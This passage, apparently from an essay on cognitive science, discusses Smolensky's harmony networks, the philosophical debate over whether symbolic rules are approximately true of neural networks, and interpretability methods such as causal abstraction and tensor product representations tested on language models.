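A correct answer satisfies all five equations, so it matches five atoms perfectly, one for each equation. No answer can match more than five. If a question has only one correct answer, that answer therefore has the highest harmony. For the question about increasing *R*₂, the correct answer is that the total resistance and the voltage across *R*₂ go up, while the current and the voltage across *R*₁ go down. The network gave this answer in 28 of 30 runs. Smolensky's proof requires very slow cooling, and each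 unit in these runs updated only about 500 times, so the two failures don't contradict it. Smolensky estimated that neurons would need about five seconds for 500 updates, which he thought was the right order of magnitude for solving such a problem intuitively.

### Competence as a set of peaks

Smolensky pictures the network's possible states as a landscape in which the height of each point is its harmony. The states that satisfy all the circuit laws are the highest peaks, and they make up a tiny fraction of the landscape. Because the circuit laws describe where these peaks are, they are, in Chomsky's terms, a theory of the network's competence, meaning what it would do with a well-posed question and unlimited time. Its performance is a random search for the peaks, and the equations for that search do not include Ohm's law. Smolensky compares this to the motion of the planets, where Kepler's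 laws describe the orbits neatly but Newton's quite different laws describe the motion from moment to moment.

A question restricts the search to the part of the landscape that is consistent with the given information. This part contains exactly one of the highest peaks if the question is well posed, and several if the question gives too little information. When there are several, the network settles on one of them, which may differ from run to run.

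If the information is inconsistent, the network cannot reach any of the highest peaks and moves towards the highest that remain. Suppose someone fixes *R*₁ and *R*₂ as up and the total resistance as down. Every available state breaks the law for total resistance, but the other four equations can all hold, for instance if the current and all three voltages go up. Such a state is among the best available. The network can therefore break a law when the inputs make this unavoidable, while still satisfying as many of the others as possible.

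If the network has too little time, it is more likely to stop away from the correct peak. Smolensky says that its performance then "degrades gracefully". He contrasts this with symbolic programs, which he calls brittle because they may deduce nothing from insufficient information and anything from a contradiction. His network needs no extra mechanism for difficult cases because it runs the same search in every case.

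This claim rests more on the mathematics than on tests. Riley and Smolensky reported a success rate for only one question, which was well posed. They described how the network handles insufficient and inconsistent information but gave no success rates for those cases, and they wrote that much work remained on how performance depends on the cooling schedule. A graceful failure can also be harmful. A program that stops for lack of information makes the problem obvious, but this network produces an answer in the same form whether or not the question determined it. A user would have to check the network's harmony, or run it several times, to tell the difference.

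### Decisions in the order of rules

Researchers usually modeled this kind of problem-solving with a production system, a program made of rules, each with a condition and an action. When a rule's condition is true, the program carries out the action, which may make another rule's condition true. In Riley and Smolensky's example, the program starts from the facts that *R*₂ has risen and *R*₁ has not changed, and infers that the total resistance has risen. Since the battery's voltage is the same, the current must have fallen. The voltage across *R*₁ has therefore fallen, so the voltage across *R*₂ must have risen.

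Nothing in the network specifies this order, and all its undetermined units keep updating throughout the run. Early on, their values flicker between + and −. As the network cools, one quantity after another stops flickering. Smolensky calls each update of a unit a microdecision, and the point at which part of the answer becomes stable a macrodecision. In Riley and Smolensky's average of the 30 runs, the quantities became stable in the same order in which the production system inferred them: total resistance, current, voltage across *R*₁, voltage across *R*₂.

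The order comes from the fixed units, whose values never fluctuate and so give steady support to the atoms that agree with them. Those atoms consistently influence the nearest undetermined quantity, the total resistance. Once the total resistance has nearly stopped changing, it acts much like another given, and the stability spreads to the current and then to the voltages. Smolensky also calculated a quantity that physicists use to detect freezing, based on how much the harmony fluctuates at each temperature. It peaked at about the time the total resistance and the current became stable.

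The macrodecisions therefore resemble the firing of rules, although no rule fires. But the evidence for their sequence is limited, because it comes from averages for one question, which don't show that every run followed the same order, and because the first two decisions came very close together.

Smolensky used the resemblance to explain how people become experts. On his account, a learner's network at first satisfies only a few constraints in one cooling, so the learner needs several conscious steps to solve a problem. With experience, the network can satisfy more constraints together and solves the problem in one step. On one symbolic account, the learner instead gradually combines small rules into larger ones, until a single stored rule gives the whole answer. For Smolensky, the rules describe what the network can reliably complete in a single cooling, and the network need not store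 any of them. A slightly different question can lead it to a slightly different answer, as if it had a rule made for the occasion. Smolensky noted that he had not tested this account with simulations.

### What the designers built in

Riley and Smolensky built the circuit network by hand instead of training it. They chose the features, worked out the legal combinations from the equations and made an atom for each. The model shows that a system of soft constraints can behave as if it followed hard rules, but not that learning would produce such a system or that a trained network would have peaks in such convenient places.

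Harmony theory includes a learning procedure. An atom's strength rises slightly whenever its pattern occurs in the environment, and falls slightly whenever the pattern occurs while the network is running without input. The strengths stop changing, on average, when each pattern is as common in the network's activity as in the environment. Smolensky proved that this procedure leads to the right strengths if the atoms' patterns are given in advance and every feature can be observed. He had no comparable proof for networks that also have to develop new features.

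The model is also an imperfect example of hypothesis (8), that a network of this kind has no complete, formal and precise description at the conceptual level. Because its feature units stand for changes in current, voltage and resistance, the same concepts a student would use, one can state its harmony function exactly in those terms. This description is numerical and looks nothing like Ohm's law, so the model still shows how different the exact laws can be from the rules. But it doesn't show how concepts could emerge from units that don't individually represent them.

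Riley and Smolensky also acknowledged that their network can analyse only one circuit. Even then, they had to include Ohm's law three times, because the network cannot apply one general law to different resistors. They suggested that an expert might have a small collection of such networks for simple circuits, but some powerful mechanism would still have to coordinate them. A production system could do this, though it would bring back the brittleness they wanted to avoid. They hoped to show that the production system was itself a parallel network, described at a higher level.

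### The room network

Smolensky's network for imagined rooms applies the same idea to everyday categories, but has no separate layer of atoms. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and to say which features each room had. They collected 16 descriptions of each type, 80 in all, and calculated the weight between each pair of features *i* and *j* from how often the two occurred together:

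weight = ln [ *P*(both) × *P*(neither) / (*P*(only *i*) × *P*(only *j*)) ]

The weight is positive if the features tend to be present or absent together, negative if one tends to replace the other, and zero if they are independent. Each unit also has a bias that reflects how common its feature is. As in the circuit model, a single number measures how well a state satisfies all the constraints. Rumelhart and colleagues call this number goodness of fit, and Smolensky treats it as harmony. Unlike the circuit model, this network has no temperature, and it increases goodness of fit until it reaches a local maximum.

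Forty units that can each be on or off have about a trillion possible combinations. When the researchers fixed the ceiling and one other feature as present, the network settled into one of five, each a typical room of a different type. With a bathtub as the other feature, it settled into a typical bathroom, which was very small. "Bathroom" describes a peak in the landscape and has no unit of its own. The same room without a bathtub is distinctly lower in that landscape.

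Psychologists use the term "schema" for a bundle of expectations about a type of thing, such as what a bathroom contains. Symbolic programs stored schemas as structures with slots that had default values. The room network has defaults too, but they depend on everything else in the room. Its typical bedroom is medium-sized. When the researchers fixed both a bed and a sofa as present, the network made the room large and added an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, which they describe as a "large, fancy bedroom". The larger schemas also contain smaller ones. The typical office has neither a window nor drapes, and adding both lowers the goodness only slightly, but adding only one lowers it more.

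Here too the researchers calculated the weights directly instead of training the network, and they adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points. The network's five peaks are unsurprising, since the descriptions came from people who were thinking of five types of room, although the data did not include the names of the types. As in the circuit model, the units stand for familiar concepts. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this and said that in a more realistic network, "television" would itself be a pattern over many units, varying with the kind of room.

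They concluded that the language of schemas approximates the language of units and weights, more accurately in some cases than in others. When a group of features is tightly connected, one part strongly predicts the rest, and saying that the network has a schema is nearly accurate. When the connections are looser, the network moves more easily between combinations of features, and there may be no definite answer to which features belong to the schema.

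## What it means for a rule to be approximately true

Smolensky called rules and schemas approximate descriptions of his networks. Several commentators on his 1988 article doubted that this idea was coherent, and he replied in the same journal issue. Their exchange is a good guide to what a claim of approximate truth must specify to be testable.

### Whether the structure does any work

In a commentary on Smolensky's article, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine saw two acceptable meanings for the claim that a symbolic theory is approximately true of a network. The theory might be an idealisation, which describes a mechanism correctly but ignores glitches in the material it is made of. Or it might describe only one part of a larger system, whose other parts also affect behaviour. In both cases, the symbols and the operations on them really exist. Smolensky denies that they exist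 at the lower level, so Antony and Levine concluded that he could only mean that the theory gets the outputs roughly right, and that its account of why the system produces them would be "fantasy".

They backed this up with a dilemma. Suppose a network's representations seem to have parts, as sentences do. If these parts don't help explain what the network does, its resemblance to a symbol system is an accident. If they do help explain it, because the weights ensure that each change of state respects them, the network simply implements the symbolic theory.

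Smolensky replied that this argument rests on an "Extremist Fallacy", the assumption that anyone who rejects implementationalism must either accept eliminativism or be incoherent. He thought that structure could have causal effects without exactly matching the symbolic theory's description of it. The overlapping patterns for coffee, for example, play nearly the same role in a network as the coffee symbol does in a program. Under his "Principle of Approximate Explanation", a rule can explain what happens wherever the lower-level laws make it approximately true, but not if it matches the system's behaviour only by coincidence.

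Smolensky seems right that the dilemma leaves out a possibility. In his network for Ohm's law, the stored patterns cause the answers, and at a low temperature they make the rule "if current and resistance rise, voltage rises" almost always correct. A few errors remain, so the network does not strictly implement the rule. But Antony and Levine's challenge still applies to any network whose insides nobody has examined, because outputs that fit a rule are not evidence that anything in the network corresponds to the rule's terms.

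Fodor and Pylyshyn, in a critique from the same year, gave a reason to expect exact structure. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and they argued that human thought is systematic in this way throughout. A symbol system explains this easily, because the same operations can arrange the same symbols into either sentence. But someone could build a network with a unit for the first thought and none for the second, so using a network does not by itself explain why the two abilities occur together.

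A network with units for roles, such as "John as subject", still cannot tell some sentences apart. To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it would switch on the units for John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, loving, and hating. It would switch on the same units for "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have real structure, with parts that combine in the right way. They thought that such a network would implement a symbol system, and that studying it would teach psychologists about the mind's hardware rather than about thinking.

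Smolensky agreed that networks need structured representations, and he credited Fodor and Pylyshyn, among others, with prompting his own research on them. In his approach, a pattern for a role combines with a pattern for whatever fills it. He denied that such networks implement symbolic computation. A network's memory retrieves a stored pattern from part of its content, and it does not do this by simulating a conventional program's memory, which stores each item at a certain location. He thought networks might likewise handle sentence structure without simulating symbolic computation, though he admitted that it would take time to find out whether they could match its power.

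Pinker and Prince had also argued that all-or-none behaviour requires all-or-none mechanisms. Smolensky answered that assuming such mechanisms explains nothing, since it only moves the property to be explained from the behaviour to the mechanism. He wanted to show how all-or-none behaviour could emerge from soft, statistical processes.

The argument from systematicity is a good reason to look for structure in any system that behaves systematically, but it supports exact structure only to the extent that the system is exactly systematic. If a network handled nearly all rearrangements of familiar sentences but failed on a few, a symbolic theory would describe it approximately, and the failures would need another explanation.

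### Whether an approximate theory is just a false one

The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, accepted for the sake of argument that Smolensky's programme would succeed, but drew a more radical conclusion from it. He thought that if symbolic theories turned out to be rough approximations with a limited range, people should conclude that the theories were false and that the things they posited did not exist. Scientists had drawn the same two conclusions about the caloric theory of heat. In the late eighteenth century, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier held that heat was caloric, an elastic fluid that penetrates bodies. The theory explained many observations and made increasingly accurate predictions, but it was replaced by the kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, because the kinetic theory predicted more, and more accurately.

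Stich expected little resistance to the first conclusion, because Smolensky himself had compared symbolic theories to classical mechanics, which is false if quantum mechanics is true. The second needed a further argument, because a false theory can be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed there were no planets. Stich knew of no general test for whether the things a false theory describes exist. He proposed asking whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to the old entities to be identified with them, and he admitted the answer would be "a judgment call".

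Stich himself thought that networks contain nothing like symbols. In a symbolic model, when someone stops believing that "the hippie touched the debutante", a negation sign is added to an existing structure. When someone learns what an echidna is, the model gains a new symbol, which it can move around and combine with others. When researchers retrain a network to change its answer about the hippie, or to answer questions about echidnas, weights change throughout the network. Stich expected that researchers would generally find no stable group of units that represented the hippie's action both before and after retraining, and no group that had come to refer to echidnas.

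Smolensky thought Stich had drawn "a strange moral" from the history of heat. Scientists gave up caloric, the fluid they had taken heat to be, but they still use thermodynamics, and the kinetic theory explains why it works. Stich himself mentions that Sadi Carnot formulated the second law of thermodynamics while still treating caloric as a real fluid, which supports Smolensky's reading. Smolensky accepted that symbols, like caloric, would turn out to be less solid than their theorists had supposed, but he expected them to survive as abstract features of the interactions among many units.

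The two disagree less than they appear to. Both deny that networks contain discrete tokens that move from place to place, and both think that symbolic laws could be useful approximations. They differ on whether patterns of activation are similar enough to symbols to be called symbols. The answer depends partly on what researchers find in trained networks, using methods such as DISCOVER, which search a network's activations for symbolic structure. Stich thought that the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires faced the same problem as symbolic theories, though he deferred the argument.

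### A rougher account, or an account of something larger

William Bechtel, another philosopher who commented on the article, pointed out that a description can be "higher-level" in two senses. It may describe the same thing as the lower-level one in less detail, as a map of a country leaves out the side streets shown on a city map. Or it may describe a whole, while the lower-level one describes its parts. Bechtel suspected that Smolensky's units describe neurons in less detail, and that concepts are wholes with units as their parts, since each concept is a pattern over many units.

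If the higher-level account is only a rougher version of the lower-level one, scientists can give it up once they have something more accurate. But an account of a whole has its own subject matter, and scientists then have to explain how the parts produce what the whole does. Bechtel therefore worried about hypothesis (8c), that complete, formal and precise descriptions are generally tractable only at the level of units. People consciously manipulate symbols, so something must produce this activity, and he thought that (8c) ruled this out. He suggested reading (8c) as a claim about the symbolic theories of the day, which research on networks might help to improve.

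Smolensky answered that (8c) applies only to intuition, and that he had proposed a network that does carry out conscious rules. This answers Bechtel's worry, but his distinction remains useful. A gas shows that both senses can apply at once. Temperature and pressure belong to the whole gas, but the gas law is still only approximately true of them. To find the law's error, one compares the pressure it predicts with the measured pressure, and the path of a single molecule is irrelevant. Likewise, one has to compare the bathroom schema with what the whole room network does, so the fact that no single unit behaves like the schema is no evidence against it.

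Robert Van Gulick added that the more exact level is not necessarily the more informative one. A higher-level regularity that persists through large changes at the lower level is often what an explanation needs. The gas law, for example, holds for gases made of very different molecules. Smolensky agreed that researchers should ask which level has the most insightful generalisations, but insisted that they also ask which level has the exact ones, because that determines what kind of network to build.

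### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test for whether a rough description captures something real. His main example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates blocks of ten black dots and ten white dots, so the picture looks like a bar code. Different versions have different amounts of random noise. One could transmit any version exactly by sending the colour of all 900 dots, or by sending the message "bar code" with a list of the dots that are wrong. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

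The full list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If each dot has a fixed 1 percent chance of being the wrong colour, an efficient code can specify the wrong dots in about 73 bits on average. It needs about 422 bits at 10 percent, 730 at 25 percent, and all 900 at 50 percent, when no trace of the bar code is left. Describing the bar code itself adds a small fixed number of bits. The pattern can therefore be real even when a quarter of the dots don't fit it, and it fades gradually as the error rate rises towards 50 percent.

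A pattern that compresses data also helps predict it. Someone who has seen only the left half of a patterned picture with 10 percent noise can guess the colours in the right half correctly nine times out of ten. Dennett also allowed that two people might describe the same data differently, one with a simple pattern and a lot of noise, the other with a complicated pattern and less noise. Both patterns can be real, and the choice between them may depend on what each person wants to predict and how much effort the prediction is worth. He used this compression test to defend ascribing beliefs and desires.

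The rule "add -ed" easily passes this test for the past-tense network. The rule and a list of the 84 irregular past tenses can replace a list of all 420. So the rule doesn't have to be either exactly true or a fiction. But Dennett's test, applied to outputs, does not answer Antony and Levine's objection. A table of past tenses copied from a dictionary would compress just as well, even though nothing in the table resembles applying a rule.

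### Soft laws

In *Soft Laws* (1990) and other work on networks, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that the laws of psychology hold only "other things being equal", and that nobody could replace this phrase with a complete list of conditions. One such law is that someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will go and get it. The law fails if the person has a heart attack on the way, but the cause lies outside psychology, and the laws of most sciences have exceptions of that sort. It also fails if the person wants to see the end of the match, remembers that the beer belongs to a flatmate, or would have to walk past someone they are avoiding. These exceptions come from the person's other beliefs and desires, and the list of them has no natural end.

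Horgan and Tienson thought that networks could explain these exceptions, since the effect of each soft constraint depends on all the others. Someone could write a rule for each exception, but the new rules would have exceptions too. One extra atom could reverse an answer in the Ohm's law network, and a large network has many more ways to override a tendency. On their view, a system can have thoughts with structure and content even if its transitions between thoughts don't follow any programmable set of rules.

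The clause "other things being equal" can protect a law from every possible counterexample. If the person stays on the sofa, one can always say that other things were not equal. A soft law therefore needs an independent limit on how often and in what circumstances it may fail. One can measure its failures without listing the exceptions, just as one can measure the noise in Dennett's picture without knowing in advance which dots are wrong.

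### A definition

A claim that some description is approximately true of a network needs four parts:

1. a **description**, which makes definite predictions in its own terms
2. a **translation** from states of the network into those terms
3. a **set of situations**, with some indication of how common each one is
4. an **error measure**, with a limit on how much error is acceptable.

In symbols, let *s*(*x*) be the state of the network in situation *x*, let *t* be the translation, and let *D*(*x*) be what the description predicts. The error in that situation is

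*e*(*x*) = distance between *t*(*s*(*x*)) and *D*(*x*)

A description is approximately true over a set of situations if its error stays within a given limit, either on average or in every case. Its range of validity is the set of situations in which it meets that standard.

The Ohm's law network shows why we must state the situations. The description is the rule about voltage, the translation maps the state of one feature unit to "up" or "down", and the error is the fraction of runs with the wrong answer. The error is about 0.8 percent at a temperature of 0.1 and about 45 percent at a temperature of 1. With a limit of 1 percent, the rule is approximately true of the network at the lower temperature and false at the higher one, although the stored patterns are the same.

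Smolensky described what a theory of such limits would look like using Touretzky's example of a thermostat whose switch bounces instead of closing cleanly. The rule is that the heating is on whenever the room is colder than the set temperature. Smolensky would start from equations for the bouncing switch and derive the rule as an approximation. The equations should also show how long the bouncing makes the rule unreliable after each crossing of the set temperature, and when the rule fails altogether, for instance if the room warms and cools so quickly that the switch never settles. Researchers can seldom do this for a large network, so they usually have to estimate where a rule holds by testing it, which covers only the situations they have tried.

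*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the related criticism that exact theories of abstraction assume a fixed environment and do not address how the abstraction depends on it. A description that works in one environment may fail in another, even if the network has not changed.

A bad translation can make a description fail even in familiar situations. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the example of adding together two kinds of cholesterol, HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. Two people with the same total may face different risks, and raising the total has no single effect. More data would not help, because the translation discards how much of the total is HDL and how much is LDL.

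### Testing the inside of a network

The definition so far allows a description to cover only a network's outputs. To answer Antony and Levine's objection, we also need to check whether the steps in the description correspond to anything that happens in the network. Causal abstraction does this by changing something inside the network, making the corresponding change in the description, and seeing whether the results still agree.

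*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. The paper gives a small network that carries out this algorithm when each object is a 0 or a 1.

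The network has four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄. Its first two hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), so both are 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is positive if it doesn't. Two more hidden units do the same for the second pair. If *a* and *b* are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, the rest of the network computes

*y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

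The answer is "yes" if *y* is 0 and "no" if it is positive. The translation maps the first two hidden units to "same" if they are equal and to "different" if they aren't, and maps the other two the same way.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but gives some of its units the values they have on another input, the source. The table shows an example in which only the first two hidden units take their values from the source.

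| Run | Input | First two hidden units | Other two hidden units | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Base with interchange | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |

The algorithm predicts this result. Its intermediate value for the first pair changes from "same" to "different", its value for the second pair remains "same", and the answer becomes "no". Two runs that each gave "yes" have combined to give "no", which would be hard to explain if these units had nothing to do with the first pair. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way under every corresponding intervention:

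*t*(result of intervention *i* in the network) = result of the translated intervention in the algorithm

The intervention is necessary because testing outputs can't distinguish the original algorithm from a rival that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then compares the results. With inputs of 0 and 1, the two algorithms give the same answers in all sixteen cases, because both output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But the network's hidden units are all 0 for the input 0, 0, 0, 0 and also for 1, 1, 0, 0, although the first and third objects match only in the former. The hidden units therefore don't record whether these objects match, so the rival is wrong about how the network works. We can conclude this without finding any symbols in the network, so Antony and Levine were mistaken to think that a symbolic theory that fell short of implementation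 could be right only about outputs.

### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern extended the theory to such cases in *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (2019) by measuring the distance between the two sides of the equation instead of requiring them to be equal. For networks, a common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that a score of 100 percent makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. Such a score doesn't guarantee anything about other interventions. A score also needs to be compared with the network's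 accuracy on the task. Wu and colleagues treated a score of about 4 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure in a network that was right 91.6 percent of the time without interventions.

If the inputs to the small network above can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the rule is only approximately true of it. The network is wrong only when neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times as large as the other, in which case it outputs "no" instead of "yes". (If *a* is the larger difference and *b* the smaller, *y* is positive when *a* − *b* > 0.99*a* + 0.99*b*, which simplifies to *a* > 199*b*.) This happens for about 0.7 percent of inputs chosen uniformly at random. Someone who knew the weights could make it happen every time, for instance with 0 and 1 as the first pair and 0.500 and 0.501 as the second. The average error can therefore be small even if the network always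 fails in the worst case, and which of the two matters depends on who or what chooses the inputs.

We could remove the error by adding a clause to the algorithm about differences that are more than 199 times as large as others. Geiger and colleagues discuss this kind of choice in general terms and hold that, strictly speaking, a network implements the more complicated algorithm that fits it perfectly, not the simple one that nearly does. But the simple algorithm may explain more and be a better guide to new cases. It also lets us say that the network has made a mistake by representing two different objects as the same, whereas the perfectly fitting algorithm includes the mistake in what the network is supposed to compute. Whether a network can misrepresent something therefore seems to depend on whether we may prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one. Dennett's test permits this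 preference but doesn't require it.

### Translations that do too much

In the small network, the translation groups individual units. Such groupings seldom work for a trained network, because each unit helps represent many things. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of units revealed the matching algorithm in a network trained on the task, but a rotation did. A rotation describes the same activations along new axes, each a weighted mixture of the original units. A computer can search for the rotation that gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy, which raises the question of how complicated a translation should be allowed to be.

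Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under some fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. The most important assumption is that different inputs always leave the network in different states, so no information is lost. A complicated enough translation can then use each state to identify the input, look up what value the algorithm would have at that point, and label the state with that value. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The theorem doesn't apply to the small network above because that network loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language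 models generally don't.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, because they used networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate step recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible non-linear translation, it reached 100 percent accuracy even on models with random weights. That accuracy must have come from the translation, because these models had learned nothing.

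One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations, because a researcher who allows every translation will find structure everywhere. In the same experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's success at the task. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to allow only linear translations. Networks may store some information in non-linear ways, so this restriction may miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite a small network that stores information non-linearly when it repeats sequences of symbols, though they knew of no confirmed case of a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

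Testing the translation on new situations helps with this problem. When Sutter and colleagues found a translation using one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, apparently because the translation had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the network. New examples that resemble the old ones are not enough, since the translations for untrained models worked on new sentences with familiar names. A claim of approximate truth is more convincing if the researcher chooses the permitted class of translations in advance, tests the result on situations of a different kind, and runs the same search on an untrained network for comparison.

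Even a linear translation can create a connection that the network never makes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a unit that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A translation can now mix this unit with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. If a researcher uses the mixture to transfer a value from a sentence about a woman to one about a man, the verb changes, as though the model chose plural verbs for women. This happens because the added unit has different values in the two sentences, and the intervention transfers that difference to the direction that controls the verb.

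They found features of this kind in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concluded that a faithful description must match the network's behavior under intervention, but that this match is not sufficient. In the imagined case, an ordinary test would expose the error, because changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence does not change the verb. The error would be harder to detect if the network behaved as the description predicts but used a different mechanism. The researcher would then need evidence that the two parts of the supposed feature also affect each other when nobody is intervening.

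## How closely symbolic descriptions fit trained networks

If a researcher can find almost any algorithm in almost any network by using a flexible enough translation, a fair test needs a rigid translation. McCoy and colleagues based their test on tensor product representations, which Smolensky developed in the late 1980s to show how a network could hold structured information. This scheme leaves researchers so little freedom that it is not guaranteed to fit a given network, so a good fit is informative.

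### Two words in one list of numbers

In this scheme, the positions in a structure are its roles, and the items that occupy them are its fillers. In "house boat", the filler "house" has the role of first word and "boat" has the role of second word. Suppose a network represents "house" by the numbers (1, 2) and "boat" by (3, 1). If it represented a phrase by adding the numbers for each word, "house boat" and "boat house" would both be (4, 3), so a boat to live in would have the same representation as a building for boats.

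A tensor product representation also assigns numbers to each role, such as (1, 1) for first word and (1, −1) for second word. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying each of the filler's numbers by each of the role's, then sums the results for all the filler-role pairs.

| Phrase | First word with its role | Second word with its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| house boat | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
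| boat house | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sums differ, and we can recover the words from them. To find the first word of "house boat", we multiply each half of (4, −2, 3, 1) by the role (1, 1) and add, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the sum of the squares of the role's numbers, gives (1, 2), which is "house". The same steps with (1, −1) give (3, 1), which is "boat". The sum therefore encodes both words and their order, even though none of its four numbers stands for a word or a position.

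The general formula, for fillers *f* and roles *r*, is

encoding = *W*(*f*₁⊗*r*₁ + *f*₂⊗*r*₂ + …) + *b*

where ⊗ is the binding operation. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the number of units in the network. This can make the structure invisible to a person looking at the numbers, but a network can easily undo it.

A network whose representations have symbolic structure can follow soft rules. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990), in *Harmonic Grammar*, assumed a network with tensor product representations and showed that the harmony of a sentence is then the sum of one term for each constituent and one for each pair of constituents. A researcher can estimate these terms from data without knowing the network's weights. The resulting rules are soft because a sentence that violates a condition only loses some amount of harmony. A model of this kind correctly predicted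 the acceptability of all but two of 760 types of French sentence. Legendre and colleagues wrote that such a model describes the underlying network "approximately and incompletely". But they specified that network only in part and never simulated it, so they were assuming that a network would represent sentences in this way.

### Replacing a network's encodings

DISCOVER tests that assumption on networks that nobody designed to have such representations. McCoy and colleagues' first example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters. One part of it, the encoder, reads the list and compresses it into a single vector, which is a list of activations. A second part, the decoder, writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. They trained ten copies, and all ten correctly reversed every list in a test set they had not seen before. The method then has four steps:

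1. The researcher chooses the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left.
2. A second model, which can only produce tensor product representations, learns to imitate the encoder's vectors as closely as possible. It does this by adjusting the numbers for the fillers and roles, along with *W* and *b*.
3. The researcher gives these imitations to the original decoder in place of the real vectors.
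4. The score is the proportion of lists that the decoder still gets completely right.

The imitating model learns only from the encoder's vectors, not from the correct answers, so it cannot score well by learning the task for itself.

The best roles gave a letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, all ten copies scored at least 99.98 percent. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well and counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense because the network has to start with the last letter. Roles that ignored position failed. McCoy and colleagues also tried identifying each letter by its two neighbours, much as Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network did with sounds. This did worse than counting from both ends, although it used 729 roles instead of 21, so the good fit did not come simply from having many adjustable numbers.

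Results were similar for three other types of network and for two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends. With roles counted from both ends, the lowest average score for any combination of network and task was 97.3 percent. Roles that ignored position fitted well when the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The networks thus seem to develop the structure that their task requires.

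### From letters to language models

A language model produces a vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at each of its layers. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop would encode the whole sentence before it. They tested this on seven language models by training a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. The network recovered every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually got more than 85 percent of word lists and more than half of complex sentences exactly right.

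When the reader received imitations instead of the real vectors, it did about as well on lists and still got every simple sentence right. For complex sentences, roles based on a word's position from both ends fitted better than roles based on grammar. The full stops therefore seem to record mainly the order of the words, so a numbered list of the words would describe them better than a diagram of the sentence's grammar.

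This experiment shows what information a reader can extract from the vectors, but not whether the language model uses it. To test that, McCoy and colleagues gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the model's vectors for the input at all 25 layers, except for wording that was the same in every example, and let the model write its answer.

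The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and described each token's vector as encoding that token and all earlier ones. GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate with vectors built from these roles as with its own. The largest gap, in arithmetic, was 2.36 percentage points.

Because a tensor product representation is a sum, a researcher can edit it by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. If the researcher changes the 3 to an 8 in its vectors, it should answer −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. Other edits moved a word to a new role, such as moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate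 was 90.3 percent. These edits are a stricter test than replacing everything at once, because GPT-OSS must respond to each part of the structure separately.

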